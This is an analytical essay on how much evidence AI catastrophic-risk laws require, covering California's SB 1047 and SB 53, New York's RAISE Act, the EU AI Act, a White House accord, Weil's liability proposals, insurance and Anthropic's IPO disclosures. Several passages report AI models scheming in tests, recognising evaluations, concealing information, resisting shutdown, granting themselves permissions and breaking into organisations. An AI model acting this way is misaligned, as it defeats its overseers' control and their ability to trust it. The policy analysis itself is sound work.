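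Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He also rejected any solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

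Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. He did not define the phrase, but it sounds like a forecast based on measurements of how AI is changing, which is a much lower standard than proof of harm. Newsom also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he praised federal efforts against "demonstrable" risks and the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks", which suggests a higher standard. A legislator who wanted to try again could not tell from the veto message how much evidence would be enough.

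Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He was right that the two objections call for different remedies, since the danger from small models is a reason to widen a bill and a lack of evidence is a reason to narrow it. He also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI experts had helped to write it, but this appeals to their authority without identifying the evidence.

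### The analysis the governor asked for

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) argues that evidence should not be limited to harm that has already happened. It says policymakers should also use historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The report points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great harm. It does not support or oppose any particular bill.

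The nuclear comparison supports their general point but makes the evidence about AI look stronger than it is. Physicists have a well-tested theory of explosions, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no theory of AI good enough to calculate from.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy describes what had changed in the nine months since the governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and the company said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. Researchers had also seen models scheme in tests and found that models could often tell when they were being tested, so the tests might understate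 the danger.

This is roughly what a trajectory analysis should contain, because it compares measured abilities with danger levels the companies had set in advance. It shows what the models could do, but not that anyone had used them to kill people. Much of it came from the companies' own reports, so Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

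### Risk beyond what existing tools allow

Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Suppose 1,000 people without training try to make a dangerous pathogen. Two succeed using search engines and textbooks, and five succeed when they also have an AI model. The marginal risk is three in a thousand. If only two succeed with the model, it adds no risk, even if its answers look alarming. Researchers can estimate marginal risk by giving volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills and letting a randomly chosen half use the model.

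The idea of marginal risk prevents lawmakers from blaming AI for information that anyone could find in a library. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. That turns a helpful question into a burden of proof that is hard to meet for future models, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

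Marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. If each new model succeeds one more time per thousand attempts than its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the increase is ten per thousand. Older tools pose almost no risk of loss of control. A search engine cannot break out of a test environment, so nearly all the risk that a model will do so is marginal.

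### Does asking for proof favour inaction?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell published *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in February 2025, four months before the California report. They criticised Newsom, Lofgren and Casado's demand for evidence, as well as a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies.

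Some researchers argue that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and that companies are willing to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

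Casper and colleagues add that industries have often called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had ties to for-profit companies that it did not disclose.

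The tobacco comparison is a fair warning about motives, but the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. By the 1960s, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and found that they died of lung cancer far more often than other people. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction by AI, so a person with no financial interest could reasonably ask for more. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the 2024 article carefully, but they do not refute it.

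Casper and colleagues have a stronger argument, which distinguishes between two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while "process" regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, because that produces the missing evidence and usually costs much less.

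They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, plans for shutting a system down, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute that studies AI.

Critics might object that process rules lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers that heavier rules were needed, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their reply is convincing, but it doesn't address the greater weakness of process rules, which is that a developer could file every report on time and still release a dangerous model. If the first clear sign of danger were the catastrophe itself, the reports would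 have provided no protection.

In practice, both groups recommend disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reports. It remains unresolved how much evidence would justify a licence requirement, a ban or a pause, and Casper and colleagues do not set a standard.

### What the legislators wrote

Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes it as an attempt to turn the expert report's recommendations into law. SB 53 consists mainly of process rules and does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

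The legislature's official findings show that it required little evidence to pass the act. In AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators found that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They cited the experts' report and testimony from hearings, but gave no probability and did not mention extinction.

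SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
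- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the size of the harm and its causes as alternative criteria, but the act requires both. A model that escaped and did little damage would meet the act's definition only if it could foreseeably have done far more.

The definition also excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which puts the idea of marginal risk into law. The other source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse a new model by pointing out that earlier models gave the same dangerous answer.

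New York started with a different standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That wording would have excluded most of the AI risks that worry people, because a 1% chance of disaster can be foreseeable and material without being probable.

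When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's financial regulator can add detailed rules without new legislation.

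The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths. The term covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A Code of Practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, lists four such risks. Developers who sign it agree to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. California requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks but mostly lets them choose what the frameworks contain.

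| Law | Harm that counts | Named causes | Models or companies covered | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by an AI system acting with little supervision | Models costing over $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune | 72 hours |
| SB 53, California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, evading control | Models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
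| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Significant effects on the EU market, with no fixed number | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Models presumed to be covered above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### Why the thresholds sit so far below extinction

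Fifty people are about one in every 160 million people alive. Willis and colleagues cite a threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe, 200,000 times as many as fifty.

A law that applied only to extinction could never be enforced, because nobody would be left to report the incident or punish the company. Lawmakers need a threshold that officials can recognise and that an event could cross while lawmakers could still respond. Fifty deaths is the scale of a plane crash or a large factory fire, which governments know how to investigate.

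A low threshold is also easier to vote for. A senator who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction may still worry that a terrorist could use a chatbot to make a nerve agent, and SB 53 requires the same safety framework for either risk. Campaigners therefore cannot treat the act as official recognition that AI might end humanity.

These laws would help prevent extinction only if smaller incidents or a developer's own tests revealed the danger first. Failed attempts might well precede an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. A system that hid its abilities until it could defeat everyone would give no such warning, and a gradual transfer of power to machines might never produce an incident to report. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a faulty military system that helped start a nuclear war.

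### How disclosure is supposed to supply the evidence

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and, whenever it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These internal summaries matter because the most capable models may spend months inside a company before anyone else sees them. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and it prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

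From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Another department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers. If the system works, legislators will no longer have to rely on what companies choose to disclose, and they can widen the law as they learn more.

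SB 53's reporting rules may miss some of the most useful evidence. Aviation safety investigators learn a great deal from near misses, but SB 53 requires a report when someone gains access to a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, only if this causes death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model that deceives them to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that none of these rules applied because nobody died and the break-in began during an evaluation.

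The Institute for Law & AI reports that OpenAI did not tell European regulators about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. Uncertainty about what the law requires may partly explain this. If companies can interpret the rules narrowly, a year with few reports was not necessarily a safe one.

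Outside audits could reveal incidents that companies fail to report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them annually, but only from 2030, to give AI auditors time to grow from what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry". The final act requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, so the evidence it produces will still come mostly from the companies it regulates.

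### What RAND's panel thought would work

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (RAND, March 2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 experts in the United States which laws and policies would encourage developers to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. They used the Delphi method over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts considered how desirable and feasible 11 categories of measures were.

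The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical about their feasibility as the rounds went on. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI lowest. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to concentrate on what they can do without comprehensive federal measures, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who test AI systems.

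The ranking does not show that voluntary standards would prevent more deaths than mandatory ones. A measure can score poorly on feasibility because Congress will not pass it, even if it would work well once passed. If legislators then drop the measure because experts called it infeasible, the experts' prediction has contributed to its failure.

The panel also had only 24 members, so a few different invitations could have changed the result. Its members worked in one country and answered in the first weeks of a new administration, before California and New York had passed their laws and more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They were right to expect more from the states than from Congress, but their doubts about mandatory audits are worth reconsidering now that outsiders have a serious failure to examine.

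### Washington's voluntary accord

In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which federal officials could examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

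1. Internal controls to track how models behave during training and use, and to keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and to fix problems.
3. Outside auditors to make an independent assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board to review the audits and make sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. According to Baker Botts, the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so the accord may improve safety inside a company without giving Congress or the public any new evidence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports criticism that the government will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was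 considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord consists of promises that the companies can abandon, and it required less evidence than a statute would have. There was no expert report or finding about the size of the risk. It was enough that the companies' agents had caused an embarrassing incident and that over 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier".

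Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article in a conservative outlet, defends the accord against formal regulation. It argues that agencies take years to write rules while AI changes much faster, and that the United States must not stall while China continues. The first argument is reasonable for detailed technical standards. But SB 53 went from proposal to signed law in less than nine months, so governments can set basic duties quickly.

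Competition with China is a serious argument against a freeze, because American companies might lose their lead. It is a much weaker argument against incident reports, which take up some employees' time but do not stop anyone from training a model. Bommasani and colleagues add that safety failures could damage the credibility of American AI abroad. China and the United States also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, so the two governments seem to think they share at least part of the problem.

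The objection that the harm is speculative has also weakened since 2024, when Lofgren could say that there was little evidence of serious harm from advanced models. AI agents have since broken into real organisations, so a lawmaker who wants rules on containment no longer has to rely on predictions. The objection still applies to extinction. Townhall cites a poll in which 63% of respondents believed that the technology could destroy humanity. A legislator may properly consider that fear, but it is not evidence that the respondents are right.

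Even Townhall calls for developers to stop racing to build systems that improve themselves. It proposes a second accord in which each company would promise to devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving users. The outside evaluators from the first accord would check compliance. This would restrict development more than anything in SB 53, but the accord itself would impose no legal penalty on a company that broke its promise.

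Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, makes a different case against new rules, warning that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that form a "moat" against competitors. SB 53 partly avoids this by placing most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Ferguson still supports scrutiny of the companies and has opened an investigation into whether several of them treated consumers unfairly or deceptively.

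He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that the group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. The group first met in late October. It is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for the harm they cause, rather than drafting new safety rules.

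## Can liability and insurance deter a harm that no court would survive to judge?

If the Super Intelligence Force relies on existing liability law instead of new safety rules, AI companies will mostly have to pay for harm only after they cause it. The prospect of paying deters a company only if somebody can sue, the company has the money, and the plaintiff can trace the harm to it. None of these conditions would hold after extinction, because there would be no plaintiff, no company and nobody to investigate.

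Liability becomes too weak a deterrent well before a disaster is large enough to cause extinction. If a company worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its owners lose $100 billion and the victims bear the rest. A disaster ten times larger would cost the owners no more, so they have no financial reason to spend extra on preventing it. The people who run the company presumably do not want to die, but they may think the risk is small or that a rival would take it anyway.

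In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He wants courts to make developers pay for that risk in smaller cases, before such a catastrophe occurs. His plan combines strict liability, a new kind of punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

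### Paying without proof of carelessness

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Weil's summary of his paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains why this is difficult with AI. The plaintiff would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the model does not count as one. If nobody knows how to control a model reliably, its developer could take every known precaution and owe nothing to a person the model injures.

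Under strict liability, an AI developer would have to pay for injuries its system caused even if it had taken reasonable precautions. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who are already held to this standard. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Weil wants courts or legislatures to add training and deploying AI systems that developers cannot predict or control to that category.

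Only a few companies train frontier models, though a developer could argue that AI is common because hundreds of millions of people use it. It would be harder to persuade a judge that training these models is highly dangerous even with reasonable care, because that is much of what the two sides disagree about. A statute could settle the question in advance.

Strict liability would still cover only injuries that happen. To cover the risk of extinction, Weil turns to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation when a defendant has behaved maliciously or recklessly. One accepted reason for them is that some wrongdoers escape liability. If victims sue a company for only one in ten of the injuries it causes, it has to pay ten times the harm in that case to bear the full cost of its behaviour. Weil applies the same reasoning to extinction, after which nobody could sue.

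Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family wins $10 million in compensation. If the same failure of control could have caused human extinction, the court would award more to account for that risk.

### An award of $8 trillion

Imagine that the jury puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. Valuing each life at $10 million, a round number somewhat below the official value of a statistical life, gives an expected harm of:

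8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

An award of $80 billion would be right if every risk of this size led to a lawsuit, but most would pass without an accident. If developers take a hundred such risks and only one leads to a case that a court can try, the award in that case has to cover all hundred, which brings it to $8 trillion.

No developer has that much money. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* put the company's value at about $1.4 trillion at the top of its expected share price range, and the award would be nearly six times that.

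The table shows how the award changes with the probability the jury finds.

| Probability of extinction | Award if every such risk reaches court | Award if one in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $80 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | $800 billion |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $80 trillion |

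If one risk in a hundred reaches court, a jury that put the probability of the harm at about one in 61 million would make Anthropic liable for all its cash and short-term investments. A probability of about one in 5.7 million would make it liable for everything the company is worth. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let a jury tell those two probabilities apart.

Once a damages award exceeds a company's value, increasing it adds no deterrence. A developer worth $1.4 trillion with a 1% chance of facing such an award expects to lose at most $14 billion, even if the expected loss to everyone else is $80 billion. It would have a financial reason to spend $10 billion to remove the risk but not $20 billion, although the public would gain in both cases. It would also have little reason to make a very dangerous model somewhat less dangerous if a single accident would bankrupt it either way.

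Still, $14 billion is a much stronger incentive than developers have now. Weil's plan could make them considerably more careful even if it fell far short of making them pay for the whole risk.

### Where the jury would get its number

On probability, Weil writes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the jury would ask what harm a reasonable person would have expected, given what the developer knew or should have known at the time. He accepts that there may be no single correct answer, and would let jurors choose a figure from the reasonable range with the help of expert witnesses.

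For extinction by AI, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. The award is proportional to the probability, so it could vary by a factor of 48. Those estimates also cover everything that all developers do until 2100, so a jury would have to work out how much of the risk came from one decision by one company. If it divided the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% equally among 1,000 risky decisions, each would carry a risk of 3.8 in a million and the award would be about $30 trillion, but there is no good reason to choose 1,000 decisions over 100 or 100,000.

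A judge might also keep an estimate of the probability from the jury, as happened with Stuart Russell's opinion on catastrophe in *Musk v. Altman*. The estimate would be more relevant under Weil's rule, because the award depends on the probability, but an expert would still need a reliable method for estimating it.

The court would also have to decide how closely the small accident was connected to the large risk. Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Better containment might have saved the hospital patient and also made a wider loss of control less likely. But if a chatbot had recommended the wrong dose of a drug, correcting its medical knowledge would barely reduce the risk of extinction, so the developer would owe little or nothing extra. Weil worries that without this condition,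 companies might prevent the minor accidents that attract lawsuits and neglect the greater danger.

The plan also depends on minor accidents happening. Weil concedes that it would not work very well if they were rare, or if the people running AI companies expected them to be rare. The plan therefore does not cover a system that behaves well until it can take control. He says it is unclear whether any politically realistic policy would do much about such dangers.

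### Constitutional limits and the cost to innovation

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. That suggests a maximum of about $90 million for the hospital patient's family, whereas an $8 trillion award would be 800,000 times their compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages would be almost entirely for harm to people outside the case, and that harm would not have happened.

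Weil says there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from risks that never came true, but the Supreme Court has come a little closer than that suggests. In 1993 it upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss in a dispute over oil and gas rights, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other side millions of dollars. However, the potential loss in that case was a business loss that a court could estimate, and it was far smaller than the loss from extinction.

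Weil accepts that judges would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and allow damages for unrealised risks, and calls both changes "big asks". He thinks the courts have the power to make them and that they fit the purpose of deterrence, but he considers legislation more likely. With a statute, developers would also know the rule before they took the risk, which matters because the Supreme Court wants defendants to have fair notice of a severe penalty. But a statute could not override the constitutional limit. A legislature might do better to charge developers a fee for dangerous training runs before any accident, since a fee is not a punishment for harm to somebody else.

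Liability on this scale would discourage useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Weil answers that companies produce too much of anything whose risks they can leave to other people, so slowing development is part of the aim. This argument is sound but incomplete, because developers do not collect all the benefits of AI either. If an AI system helped to cure a disease, most of the gain would go to patients. A developer that paid for all the harm it might do but received only part of the benefit would be too cautious, and patients would go without treatments that were worth the risk.

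Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for businesses could also hurt the people it should protect by raising the cost of insurance. Companies would presumably pass that cost on to ordinary users through higher prices.

### What insurers will cover

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A developer that underestimated the danger would then have to persuade an insurer to cover it, and the insurer would have its own money at stake. The requirement would apply before anyone was hurt, so it would partly make up for the lack of small accidents.

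An insurer has no more reason than a developer to worry about a claim that nobody would survive to make. The risk of extinction would affect its premiums only through punitive damages awarded in smaller cases. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so a statute would have to permit that coverage. The insurer would also risk no more than its policy limit.

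Insurers seem reluctant to take on even much smaller AI risks. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, an article by lawyers who advise policyholders. The count probably overstates how much coverage they have withdrawn, since an insurer may file the same exclusion in many states, and the lawyers say that few exclusions have reached customers' policies so far. Special AI policies exist, but some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

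In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. That coverage is less than 0.4% of the $80 billion expected harm in the example. If the law required developers to insure the whole sum, they probably could not buy enough coverage and would have to stop. Requiring only as much as insurers were willing to sell would leave nearly all the risk with the public.

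The market may grow, as it did for cyberattacks. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, older policies covered some cyber losses without mentioning them, but insurers then excluded those losses and later sold separate policies for them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that this took about 20 years, and that insurers never found a way to verify customers' security well enough to improve it. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation. Such a database would help insurers price the risk of break-ins and faulty agents, but not the risk of extinction.

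### The nuclear model

Private insurers could not cover the worst nuclear accidents either. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American nuclear power station must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and the owners' contributions together provide about $16 billion. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest. After a serious release of radiation, operators can lose most of their usual defences, so victims may not have to prove negligence.

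The pool gives each reactor owner a reason to care whether the others operate safely. A similar pool could work among AI developers. Six companies could raise $16 billion by paying about $2.7 billion each, which Anthropic could easily afford. Victims of a serious AI accident would know whom to sue and could expect payment.

However, the cap makes the scheme a very weak deterrent to extinction. With a 1% chance that a risk reached court, the whole industry would expect to pay at most $160 million for a risk worth $80 billion. Nuclear safety also depends on regulation, since an operator needs a federal licence to run a reactor and inspectors can have it shut down.

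Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on the nuclear precedent but does not treat it as a replacement for regulation. He argues that clear liability and compulsory insurance can direct money towards risk modelling and safer design, which would also help future regulators. This seems the best reason to copy the nuclear scheme, since insurers who had to price a large AI accident would at least pay people to study how one might happen.

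### Standards and rules in advance

Another possibility is to keep negligence but require developers to follow recognised safety standards. A plaintiff could then point to the standard the company had ignored, and the jury would not have to calculate the cost of extinction. Even if the jury did compare costs, it would only have to decide whether the risk was above a rough threshold, not how far above. For example, if each life is valued at $10 million, a $1 billion precaution that would remove a risk of killing eight billion people is worth taking whenever that risk is above about one in 80 million.

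A company that met a poor industry standard might escape liability for negligence, although courts can find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not provide them. Unlike the tug company, which could have bought radios, AI developers have no proven method of keeping a superintelligence under control. A negligent developer would also pay only for injuries that had already happened, so its expected liability would still exclude extinction.

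Regulators can stop a training run or fine a company for skipping a test before anyone is hurt, so these powers don't depend on anyone surviving a disaster. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung therefore see liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until there is proper regulation. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because liability directly addresses what he considers the core problem, that developers can impose risks on other people without paying for them.

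His argument for liability is good when an accident leaves victims whom courts can compensate. A developer knows its own models better than an official does, and if it has to pay for the damage, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. For extinction, his plan relies on a jury to put a price on the risk. If jurors can do that, an agency with its own technical staff could probably do it earlier.

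### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the registration statement it had to file before selling shares. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also warned that it may become less able to measure whether models are aligned as the models get better at concealing their objectives. The October document already contained the warning about the insurance industry's limited capacity that the nonprofits cite from a filing of 10 November.

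The law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, and people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement was misleading. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A company may therefore have to disclose an enormous loss that it considers very unlikely. Anthropic's warning therefore does not show that the company thinks extinction is likely.

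The length of Anthropic's risk disclosure doesn't show that either. It runs to more than 90 pages, compared with fewer than 40 for SpaceX, which also develops frontier AI. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before selling shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. A company can list many risks without dwelling on the one most likely to frighten off buyers.

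According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic disclosed that models in tests had concealed information and tried to resist shutdown, and that some had behaved differently when they seemed to recognise an evaluation. Bloomberg Law quotes the company as saying models had been "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". A plaintiff using Weil's rule could cite these findings to show what Anthropic knew when it released a later model, but the jury would still need a probability from another source.

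By the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations to investors, they had ordered about six times as many shares as it was offering. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, and as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor therefore has no financial reason to demand a lower price for the risk of extinction, so the large orders don't mean that investors had judged that risk to be small.

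## Does international law oblige states to prevent human extinction?

Investors and insurers have no financial reason to guard against human extinction, so the job falls to governments. Some lawyers, including Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, think international law already requires governments to prevent it. No treaty states this duty in general terms, and *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* notes that only a handful of studies have examined whether existing international law is fit for such risks.

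In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, Wilson (2013) concluded that any country was more or less free to develop dangerous new technologies without practical safeguards. He examined the treaties that might cover bioengineering, such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms, and found none sufficient. He did not analyse AI in the same way because he thought its dangers were further off. Wilson proposed a new treaty based on precaution, with a body of experts, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publications.

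A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Lawyers who think a duty already exists derive it from rules that states and judges made for other purposes.

### Harm that crosses a border

The most promising of these rules began with a dispute over a smelter in British Columbia whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The judges said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

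The court drew on such cases to develop a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control. This duty is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty on the subject.

The duty requires due diligence, which means taking all reasonably available measures. A state that takes them has not broken the law if the harm happens anyway. States must pass suitable laws and enforce them against private companies, assess the risks, and sometimes warn and consult other states. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on hazardous activities that expressly cover a low probability of disastrous harm. A state therefore could not ignore a risk of extinction just because extinction was unlikely.

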